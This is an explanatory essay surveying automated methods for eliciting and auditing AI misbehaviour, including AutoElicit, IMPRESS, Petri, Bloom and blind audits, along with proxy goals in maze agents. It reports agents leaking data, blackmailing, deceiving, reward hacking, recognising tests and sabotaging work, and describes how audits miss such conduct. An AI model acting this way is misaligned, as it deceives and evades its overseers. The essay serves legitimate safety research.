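These figures do not measure how often the agents do harm in ordinary use. If an agent did harm in 5% of its runs regardless of the wording, ten attempts would have a 40% chance of producing at least one harmful run. To rule this out, the researchers ran each original task five times and, for Haiku and Operator, kept only the tasks with no harmful run. This is a fairly weak filter, because an agent that does harm 20% of the time has a 33% chance of five clean runs. They did not filter the Opus seeds this way, so its higher rates are not directly comparable.

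The successful instructions often worked on other agents too. Jones and colleagues ran 117 of them, all checked by people, three times each on seven other agents. Depending on the agent, between 35.0% and 53.8% of the instructions led to harm at least once.

### Writing scenarios around a motive

In *The Shadow Self*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) generate whole scenarios instead of rewording existing tasks. Their framework, IMPRESS, pairs each of five possible motives, such as avoiding oversight or saving effort, with each of five kinds of harmful act, such as deception or leaking private data. For each of the 25 combinations, a model writes 100 scenarios. Each contains a role for the agent, a problem, a fact that might prompt the harmful act, and both a safe and a harmful way to solve the problem. The model then adds message logs and working tools. The researchers removed near-duplicates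 and scenarios that failed an automated quality check, which left 1,396 of the 2,500.

In one scenario, the agent summarises patient records for doctors at an overwhelmed hospital. It has one tool for summarising cases and another for uploading files to an outside service. The harmful act is uploading the records to that service to save time.

The researchers tested 21 agents and used GPT-4o as the judge. On average, the agents committed the harmful act in 20.9% of scenarios. The rate ranged from 10.7% for Claude 4.5 to 25.6% for the small model Qwen3 1.7B. The average was 26.0% when the motive was saving effort and 15.8% when it was resisting shutdown. The type of act made a much larger difference. Agents disclosed sensitive data in 41.5% of the scenarios designed to test for it, but used blackmail in only 0.3%.

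IMPRESS does not revise a scenario after the agent has acted, so it is closer to random generation with a filter than to ACCEL. Its rates are easier to interpret because nobody selected the scenarios based on the tested agents' behavior in them.

### Auditors that play the user

In Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), a person chooses the scenario by writing a short instruction that describes the situation and what to look for. An auditor model then plays the user and invents the tools and their results. If a conversation is unproductive, the auditor can return to an earlier point and try something else, so much of the search takes place within a single scenario. A judge scores the finished transcript on 36 scales, such as self-preservation and deceiving the user.

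In its first trial, Anthropic ran 111 instructions on 14 models. Five models took turns as auditor and judge, which produced 555 records and 2,775 sets of scores for each model tested.

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a companion tool that measures how common a behaviour is once a researcher has named it. Bloom writes scenarios to bring out the behaviour, runs the agent through them and scores each run from 1 to 10. The researchers measured four behaviours in 16 models, with three sets of 100 runs for each behaviour and model.

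To check these measurements, they gave models hidden instructions to follow one of ten odd habits. Bloom distinguished the altered models from the ordinary ones for nine of the ten. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed about as often. This test was easier than a blind audit, because Bloom had an exact description of each habit, while the searcher in a blind audit does not know the planted objective. In 2026, Anthropic combined the two tools and handed Petri's development to the nonprofit Meridian Labs.

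### No best return to compare with

A solver can compute exact regret in the cheese maze, but nobody can calculate the best return for a request to tidy a shared folder, so these systems use a judge's rating instead. Anthropic warns that Petri's overall scores are rarely useful in absolute terms, though they can help compare models.

Like regret, some of the quality checks rule out scenarios where the agent could not have succeeded, the equivalent of a maze with sealed-off cheese. IMPRESS requires every scenario to have a safe solution, and AutoElicit requires every instruction to have a safe interpretation. But a model judges whether a scenario meets these requirements, and unlike regret, neither check measures how much better the agent could have done.

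Another agent could provide a comparison, as the antagonist does in PAIRED. That agent would have to complete the task as well as avoid harm, because an agent too weak to do anything can look safe when a search scores only harm. Chen and colleagues saw this with Qwen3 0.6B, the smallest model they tested. It committed the harmful act in only 16.6% of scenarios, the lowest rate of the eight Qwen3 models, probably because it often failed to do anything meaningful. When they counted only the runs that solved the user's problem, harmful acts were most common at around 1.7 billion parameters and became less common in larger models.

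### Judges that err

Jones and colleagues had people check a sample of their judge's verdicts. The checkers confirmed 79.5% of the runs marked harmful and 98% of the 50 runs marked harmless. Jones and colleagues then tested Claude 4.5 Opus on the seeds that had led Haiku to do the most severe harm. With GPT-5 rewriting the instructions, the judge reported harm for 93.3% of the operating-system seeds, but people confirmed it for only 56.7%. For tasks across several applications, the figures were 90.0% and 80.0%.

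Searching makes a judge's false positives more common in the results, because the program stops as soon as the judge flags a run as harmful. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless runs, ten attempts with a harmless agent have an 18% chance of producing a false success.

The agreement figures also need a baseline. Chen and colleagues report that people and the researchers' judge agreed in 95% of 60 runs on whether the agent had committed the harmful act. But if a fifth of the runs were harmful, a judge that always answered "no" would agree with people 80% of the time. A ready-made safety filter, Llama Guard 4, did no better than that. It reviewed 400 runs, 80 of which the researchers' judge had marked harmful. The filter flagged one of those 80 and five that the judge had marked harmless.

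The choice of judge also affects the results. Anthropic found that GPT-5 gave three OpenAI models lower misalignment scores than other judges did, which may reflect a bias towards its own family. When the same judge scored records twice, the two sets of scores typically correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Gupta and colleagues compared 11 judges with human scores on 40 records. Claude Opus 4.1 came closest, with a rank correlation of 0.86, but the researchers had refined the judge's instructions partly by studying its mistakes.

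Anthropic made Petri's judge quote evidence from the record before writing its summary, and found that the judge then invented fewer details. AutoElicit uses three models to check the quality of its instructions. Agreement among the models was only moderate, so a single model's judgment would have been an unreliable basis for accepting an instruction.

### Scenarios that suggest the behaviour

A written scenario can easily reveal to the agent what the tester hopes to see, while moving the cheese does not reveal this to the mouse. *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses one model to rewrite each scenario until another model rates the conflict between success and safety as sharp enough. The agent then chooses from a list in which half of the actions are harmful. Two of the actions, one safe and one harmful, end the round.

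Most of the ten models tested had a misalignment rate above 65%. But an agent that chose at random would be as likely to end a round with the harmful action as with the safe one, so the baseline for these rates is about 50% rather than zero. The result shows what agents do when a story pushes them towards harm and offers the harmful action as an option. It gives little evidence of how often they would come up with that action themselves.

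Petri's auditor had a similar problem. When Anthropic tested whether agents would report wrongdoing on their own initiative, some agents told the user about their concern and waited. The auditor then asked leading questions such as "Are there any authorities that should know?" If an agent then contacted the authorities, it might have done so only because the auditor had suggested it. Clearer instructions for the auditor partly fixed the problem.

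#### Changing one fact at a time

Anthropic then changed individual features of these scenarios to see which ones affected the agents' behavior. The agents worked for fictional companies on routine tasks, with evidence of wrongdoing buried in the files. They were more likely to report the wrongdoing outside the company when they worked autonomously and when the company's leaders were involved in it. Dramatic remarks in the files, such as a warning that a regulator must not find out, made a measurable difference for only two of the models.

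The most informative change was to remove the wrongdoing. In one version, the company dumped clean water into the ocean. According to the files, this was safe, but they also contained messages about keeping it "under wraps". Agents still sometimes tried to report the company, though less often. They were therefore partly responding to the kind of story they were in, although in the original scenarios this behaviour could have looked like a goal of preventing harm.

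Writing such comparisons automatically is harder. Gupta and colleagues say that Bloom cannot guarantee that two scenarios differ by exactly one word. *SIGMA* (Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues, 2026) instructs a model to write pairs that differ in one decisive fact, such as whether the agent has permission to act. The model then checks its sample answers against its own marking criteria and a written description of good behaviour. It also checks that the task is hard enough for at least one of its attempts to fail. None of these checks compares the two scenarios to confirm that nothing else has changed.

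Zhang and colleagues used their 7,137 pairs to train the model that wrote them, not to test agents. Training reduced the average rate of unethical actions from 79.1% to 3.8% on a separate set of scenarios about an email agent facing replacement. The result covers the whole method, so it does not show how much the pairing contributed.

### Agents that recognise a test

An agent that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, so a search may find no harm only because the agent recognised the test. Generated scenarios contain many clues that they are tests. Some of Petri's messages were dated 2024, although some of the models had been trained on later data. Its simulated users also wrote "curious" 233 times as often as real users did. In Bloom's runs, only Grok 4 and three Claude 4.5 models repeatedly remarked that they seemed to be in a test.

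One remedy is to discard suspicious runs. Gupta and colleagues tried this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 when testing whether models favour themselves when they are supposed to judge neutrally. When they removed runs that scored high for lack of realism, invalidity or test recognition, the measured rate of self-preference rose slightly. This method misses runs in which the agent recognised the test but gave no sign of it.

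Another remedy is to make the scenarios more realistic. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added measures to do this, along with 70 new scenarios. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) gave the auditor system prompts, tool definitions and code from real deployments. The audits' realism score, which measures how hard they are to distinguish from real use, rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The rate of reward hacking, where an agent exploits flaws in how its work is scored, did not change significantly. Perhaps recognising a test had little effect on this behaviour, or perhaps the agents could still recognise the tests from the remaining clues.

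A realistic environment may not be enough, because the task itself can reveal that it is a test. After the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) improved its testing software, models could no longer reliably distinguish ordinary tasks run in that software from real deployment data. When asked, however, they could still distinguish alignment tests from ordinary use.

When Chen and colleagues told GPT-4.1 directly that its scenarios were real, it committed the harmful act in 21.25% of them, compared with 18.75% when they told it the scenarios were simulated. The researchers treat this as a meaningful effect, but the difference is only ten scenarios out of 400, which chance could explain.

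### A harmful act or a consistent goal

Most of these results show that an agent did something harmful, not that it has a proxy goal. The same is true of the case studies in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), which describe frontier models sabotaging code and assisting fraud, among other failures. To infer a proxy goal from such cases, a tester would have to check whether the hypothesized goal predicts what the agent does in new scenarios.

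AutoElicit is designed to count only deliberate harm, so clicking "Delete" instead of "Save" by mistake does not qualify. The judge looks for harmful plans in the agent's written reasoning. Jones and colleagues consider this reasoning an imperfect guide to intent, and Operator does not provide it. An agent can also do harm deliberately because it has misunderstood the request. In the account example, the agent changed the security of the whole machine because it thought the task required this. That misunderstanding explains its behaviour in one episode but does not show that it would pursue weaker security elsewhere.

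The wider pattern in the AutoElicit results also suggests a missing safeguard more than a single goal. An automated analysis sorted 437 successful instructions for Haiku into 99 categories and then 29 clusters. In one recurring pattern, vague requests to clean up led the agent to delete too much. Jones and colleagues conclude that the agents do not reliably follow basic principles, such as preserving data and limiting the scope of changes, unless the instruction states them explicitly.

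The IMPRESS results suggest a more specific candidate, "finish quickly". Chen and colleagues read 20 harmful runs and found that in 16 of them the agent recognised competing values but put something like efficiency or convenience ahead of safety. This goal would fit those runs and the higher rate of harm in scenarios about saving effort. However, the motive is part of the scenario's design, not inferred from the agent's behaviour, and agents committed the harmful act in only about a quarter of the effort-saving scenarios. Any such goal also depends heavily on context, since GPT-4.1's overall rate of harm was 17.0% with a risk-averse persona and 25.75% with a risk-tolerant one.

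Two versions of a hospital scenario could test this candidate, one where the outside service is faster than the agent's own tool and one where it is slower. An agent that uploads the records only when this saves time is probably putting speed first. If it uploads them in both versions, it may simply favour the outside service, a fault that Chen and colleagues saw in two of the 20 runs.

Bloom's results on self-preference come closer to showing a consistent unintended preference. The agent has to choose the best of several options, one of which is labelled as the agent's own work. The intended goal is a neutral choice, and an agent that favours its own work should pick the labelled option across many kinds of decision. Gupta and colleagues found roughly the same ranking of four Claude models as an earlier test, and Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased in nearly every version of the experiment.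 But the preference was not fixed, since Claude Sonnet 4 more often identified the conflict of interest and declined to judge its own option when it had more room to reason.

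## Whether automated search finds proxies that people miss

A designer who suspects that a mouse runs to the corner rather than to the cheese can test this in a few minutes by moving the cheese by hand. Automated search is more valuable if it exposes proxy goals that nobody suspected. In a fair comparison, people have missed a proxy if follow-up tests confirm it and informed people with the same agent and budget did not propose it.

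People also have to write down their proposals before they see the search results. Someone who has already watched a mouse run past the cheese to an empty corner will probably overestimate their chance of having predicted that mistake.

By this standard, a thousand new mazes in which the mouse runs to the corner count as one proxy, and a maze in which it gets stuck does not count as a proxy. If people had ten episodes and the search had 30,000, the extra episodes alone may explain why only the search found a given proxy.

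### Proxies that people guessed first

People guessed the best-known proxy goals before anyone ran the experiments. In 2019, Evan Hubinger proposed training an agent on mazes with a green arrow at the exit, then moving the arrow to see whether the agent would seek the arrow or the exit. His suggestion led to the maze in which Langosco and colleagues kept the cheese in one corner.

Matthew Barnett described the keys-and-chests game in the same year. He reasoned that an agent trained with few keys and many chests would learn to collect as many keys as possible, because it would nearly always run into a chest on the way to the next key. He compared this to the human appetite for calories, which was useful when food was scarce. He expected an agent given plenty of keys to spend all its time collecting them and earn no reward. The 2022 experiment confirmed that the agent learned this proxy, but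 it did not show the full effect he expected, since the agent still opened chests.

The agents that Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained on random levels overvalued keys even though they saw a complete map. One reader of Barnett's proposal had thought this more likely if the agent could see only the squares around it. The reader argued that an agent that saw the whole maze would more easily learn the best route and would still do well in the test. In this case, the proxy was easier to guess than the conditions under which an agent would learn it.

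These examples probably overstate how well people can guess proxies. Researchers have to think of a proxy before they can build a demonstration around it, so the published examples leave out any that nobody thought of. Hubinger wanted a game whose proxies were obvious enough to test, so that the demonstration would be clear. He recognised this problem too, noting that the worry about much more advanced systems is that their environments will contain too many possible proxies to test.

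Regret-based search has not yet been shown to find proxies that people miss, because Abdel Sadek et al. planted the proxies that their search exposed. Uesato et al. and Xu et al. compared their failure searches with random testing and other programs. None of these experiments directly compared environment search with people, though others may have done so.

### Guesses that were nearly right

People can also guess a proxy and then overlook evidence that it doesn't fully explain the agent's behavior. Mini and colleagues expected their maze agent to have two goals: reaching the cheese and reaching the top-right corner. In some mazes the agent went to neither place, and they dismissed these cases as exceptions. They later called this a mistake and concluded that the agent's goals were richer than those two.

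Random generation helped the researchers correct their description of the agent's behaviour. They had noticed in videos that distances seemed to affect its choices, so they tested this on 10,000 random mazes. The distance between the cheese and the corner had the strongest influence. The agent was more likely to go for cheese that was close to the corner, even when getting it meant leaving the path to the corner. The researchers had expected the agent to choose the cheese more often when the fork in its path was near the corner, but the statistical model gave the opposite sign. Their later analysis suggests that this result was an artefact of correlated distances.

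Before publishing, the team invited outsiders to predict the results. One respondent gave a probability of at least 70% to each of the three distances that the final model used, and only 35% to the distance that had the wrong sign. The respondent also gave 92% to a related distance, measured in steps, which did not hold up as a separate influence. This is one forecast, and all participants knew where the cheese had been in training, but it suggests that informed people can anticipate fairly subtle features of a proxy when they know what training kept fixed.

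### Predicting which goal training selects

A reliable theory of which goals agents learn would reduce the need for guesswork and search. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, an essay based on a summer-school discussion, proposes that training tends to select the simplest goal that works on the training levels. A goal that needs fewer of the network's parameters leaves the others free to vary, so more parameter settings produce it. In a network with three parameters, for example, the settings that produce a goal form a surface if the goal fixes one parameter and a line if it fixes two, and training is more likely to land on the surface.

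The essay applies this idea to agents whose behaviour was already known. In the game with monsters, an agent that collects only apples or only shields does badly in training. The goal "collect shields and apples" works, and it is simpler than "collect shields while monsters exist, and collect apples". The agent behaved as if it had learned the simpler goal.

The CoinRun example is less convincing. The designer's goal was just to get the coin, which is about as short to state as "go to the end of the level". The essay instead compares going to the end with "pick up the coin and go to the end", which is clearly more complex. Whether getting the coin takes more parameters than going to the end depends on how the network processes images, and the essay includes no experiments that measure this.

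In a third example, an agent chops trees, and new trees grow faster when more are standing. It first learns to chop whatever it can, and later to chop only when more than six trees remain. If agents often learn simple rules first, the goal a tester finds may depend on when training stopped.

The dish experiments of Abdel Sadek and colleagues give some support to a related idea, that agents prefer goals that are easy to detect. But Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that retraining an agent with a different random seed can change its preference, so even a good theory may give only the probability of each preference. Those probabilities could still help determine which features a search program varies first.

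### Surprises from optimisation

Optimisation has a long record of producing results that its designers did not foresee. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 examples from the work of over 100 researchers. Sixteen are new first-hand accounts, and the rest come from public sources such as interviews and papers. The work is a sequel to a 2020 collection about evolutionary algorithms.

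Some of the surprising results were useful discoveries. In its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played on the fifth line in a position where players learn to use only the third or fourth. Some players thought the operator had made a mistake, but the move helped it win. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, rediscovered the standard corner openings that people had developed over centuries, then dropped some in favour of its own.

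Other surprises were failures. In one video game, an agent sought out drug-induced hallucinations that let it fake success, and other systems got around human oversight in physical manipulation tasks. Two of the collection's five categories cover systems that gamed a training signal or broke the intended limits of their environment, and a third covers similar failures in large pretrained models.

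This record is a good general reason to expect surprises from environment search, because a program that optimises a clear score can find things that experts overlook. But it is weak evidence about proxy goals, for several reasons:

- Many of the failures are cases of specification gaming, not goal misgeneralization.
- The programs usually searched for better behaviour, not for levels that expose a fault in an agent.
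- Dharna and colleagues chose the examples because they were surprising. The collection cannot show how often people would have foreseen such results if someone had asked them beforehand.

The same tendency could also work against environment search. The rules of Go determine exactly who has won, but a search that maximises *estimated* regret can score highly by finding levels where the estimate is wrong, as ACCEL did in keys and chests.

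Searches over levels have also surprised researchers. Ruderman and colleagues found simple mazes in which agents failed, but those agents may only have lost competence rather than pursued a proxy goal. People can also expose hidden failures without a search program, as Delfosse and colleagues did by simplifying Atari games on which their agents had trained.

### Blind audits of language models

The nearest direct comparison between people and programs comes from research on language models. In a blind audit, one team trains a model to have a hidden objective, and other teams try to identify it. Marks and colleagues ran such an audit in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), and three of the four teams of people identified the objective.

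Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes a language model agent that later attempted the same task. The agent could chat with the model under investigation, search its training data and inspect its internal activity. It found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts. It tended to stick to its first hypotheses, so the researchers ran many agents in parallel and had another program pool their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%.

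Four teams are too few for a precise comparison. If each team had only a single investigator's 13% chance of success, the probability of three or more succeeding would be below 1%, so the teams were almost certainly better than a single investigator. With the pooled investigators' 42% chance, that probability would be about 20%, so the result does not establish that the teams were better than the pooled investigators.

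People and the automated investigator also worked under different conditions. The researchers developed the investigator on the same audit that they used to test it, which may have inflated its success rate. People can attempt an audit only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but researchers can restart a program from the same state as often as they like.

Anthropic also tested a program that holds hundreds of conversations with a model and looks for any concerning behaviour. It found seven of ten planted behaviours without being given a description of them, but a person had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

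#### Evidence that only a person noticed

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) studied this division of labour more closely. The researchers trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic and included two harmless ones for comparison. An auditing program produced about 2,100 transcripts per audit from roughly 700 starting instructions. One of the researchers, who does similar work in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to classify the five models.

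He classified all five models correctly. Tossing a coin for each would have given him a 1 in 32 chance of doing so. The program's own report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs.

The program's summaries of individual transcripts had nearly always flagged the sabotage, but the overall report left these examples out, and thousands of other transcripts diluted the average scores. The auditor found the other two saboteurs by reading the transcripts with the highest scores for concerning behaviour. However, he did not discover during the audit that one saboteur, when given the start of a sentence about its next deployment, completed it with a plan to insert vulnerabilities.

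This test was easy in some respects, because the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide. But the harmless models used for comparison made the test harder, since they misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do. Treutlein and colleagues say the program would have caught all three saboteurs on its own if they had been compared with a released model.

#### More varied questions

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested which tools help an automated investigator most. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery and secret loyalty to a country, in copies of one language model. They trained each behaviour in two ways and used two methods to stop the model from confessing, which gave 56 models. The investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and could submit ten guesses each time.

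With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The most effective tool, which used a second model to write many varied plain-text openings for the suspect model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. When the investigator had to write such openings itself, it did no better than with chat, so generating varied openings automatically helped, at least for this investigator.

The improvement depended on how the suspect model had learned its behaviour. The best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time on models trained on documents describing the behaviour. These were half of the 56 models, so the overall figure implies a success rate of only about 31% on the other half, which were trained on examples of the behaviour.

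The choice of starting scenarios also mattered. One tool gave the investigator summaries of conversations that Petri produced from its standard instructions. With this tool, the investigator identified excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 attempts, up from 17. But its successes on a behaviour related to animal welfare fell from 60 to 37, and its overall success rate fell to 30.9%. The standard instructions mostly concern opportunities for serious sabotage, so they covered many of the planted behaviours poorly.

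The table compares the results.

| Hidden behaviour | People | Programs alone |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden goal | 3 of 4 teams | 13% for one investigator, 42% for pooled investigators |
| Three saboteurs among five models | One person using a program's transcripts classified all five correctly | 1 of 3 saboteurs exposed |
| 14 behaviours in 56 models | Not tested | 35.5% with chat, 58.0% with the best tool |

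### From audits to mazes

The audits suggest that people are still important for recognising what a search has found. In a buffer of 4,096 mazes, people could easily overlook one that exposes an unsuspected proxy, especially if a program reported only average regret.

In other ways, the audits provide little evidence about environment search. A tester can ask a language model about itself or let it complete a revealing sentence, but can learn about a mouse's goal only from its behaviour or its network. The researchers also deliberately trained the hidden behaviours into the language models, and Anthropic acknowledges that such behaviours may not be representative of those in real models.

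Anthropic reports that searching the training data was one of the keys to success in the hidden-goal audit. People might gain a similar advantage in the cheese maze by reading the level generator, which would show within minutes that the cheese never moves. They should therefore be hard to beat when a generator has only a few settings. With hundreds of settings, or a neural network that produces the levels, people may be unable to list everything that stays fixed, so automated search would have a better chance of finding a proxy they missed.

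### An experiment that would decide the matter

A direct test could use many agents with hidden proxies and give people and programs equal resources. It might work as follows.

1. The organisers build a maze game with 200 variable features and train 40 agents. For 30 of them, a program randomly picks a feature, or a combination of features, and ties it to the position of the cheese during training. The organisers check that each of these agents has learned the resulting proxy. The other ten agents train on varied levels and serve as controls.
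2. Every group of testers gets the finished agents, the simulator, the reward function and the training generator.
3. Two groups design test levels by hand. A third examines levels from random generation, and a fourth examines levels from a regret-based search. Each group may use 30,000 episodes and four hours of human time per agent.
4. For each agent, a group may propose up to three proxies. It has to write down what each one predicts in new levels.
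5. Referees run the agent on fresh levels and count the proxies whose predictions hold. They also record the false claims, including any about the control agents.

The program's random choice in the first step is important because people would plant only proxies they can think of. The referees should also count confirmed proxies that nobody planted, since these are closest to what a designer would face in practice.

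The human time has to be equal because a search returns levels, and someone still has to work out what those levels have in common. Each tester should see an agent only once, as in the language-model audits.

The second group working by hand provides a baseline, because any two groups of people will miss different things. Suppose this second group confirms four proxies that the first group missed. If the search group also confirms four that the first group missed, the search has added no more than another group of people would. The search group would have to confirm clearly more than four to support the claim that search finds what people miss. If random generation did equally well, the improvement would be due to the large number of levels and not to regret.

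### Estimating how many proxies remain

Nobody knows how many proxies there are to find in a real environment, but the overlap between two searches gives a rough estimate. Suppose an automated search confirms 12 proxies and people confirm 10, with 6 in common. Together they found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16.

The search found 6 of the 10 proxies that people found, or 60%. If the two methods are independent, the search should also have found about 60% of all the proxies. The estimated total is therefore

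12 / 0.6 = (12 × 10) / 6 = 20,

which leaves about 4 that neither method has found.

The estimate is imprecise because the numbers are so small. If the overlap were 5 instead of 6, the estimated total would be 24, with 7 proxies still unfound. An overlap of 7 would give a total of about 17, with 2 unfound. Testers might also disagree about whether "go to the corner" and "go to the door in the corner" are one proxy or two, which alone could change the overlap.

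The assumption of independence is a bigger problem, because some proxies are easier to find by any method. Suppose 5 proxies are so obvious that both methods always find them, and another 35 are hard to find. If the search finds 7 of the hard ones and people independently find 5, they should have about 7 × 5 / 35 = 1 in common. The search has again found 12 proxies and people have found 10, with 6 in common, but 24 remain unfound instead of 4.

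The estimate can also be too high. If the search is good at finding proxies that depend on wall layouts and people are good at finding those that depend on the meaning of objects, the two sets will overlap little, which inflates the estimate. If a proxy shows only when a feature outside the parameter space changes, neither method can find it and the estimate leaves it out.

The organisers of the experiment with planted proxies could measure these errors by comparing the estimate with the number of proxies they planted.
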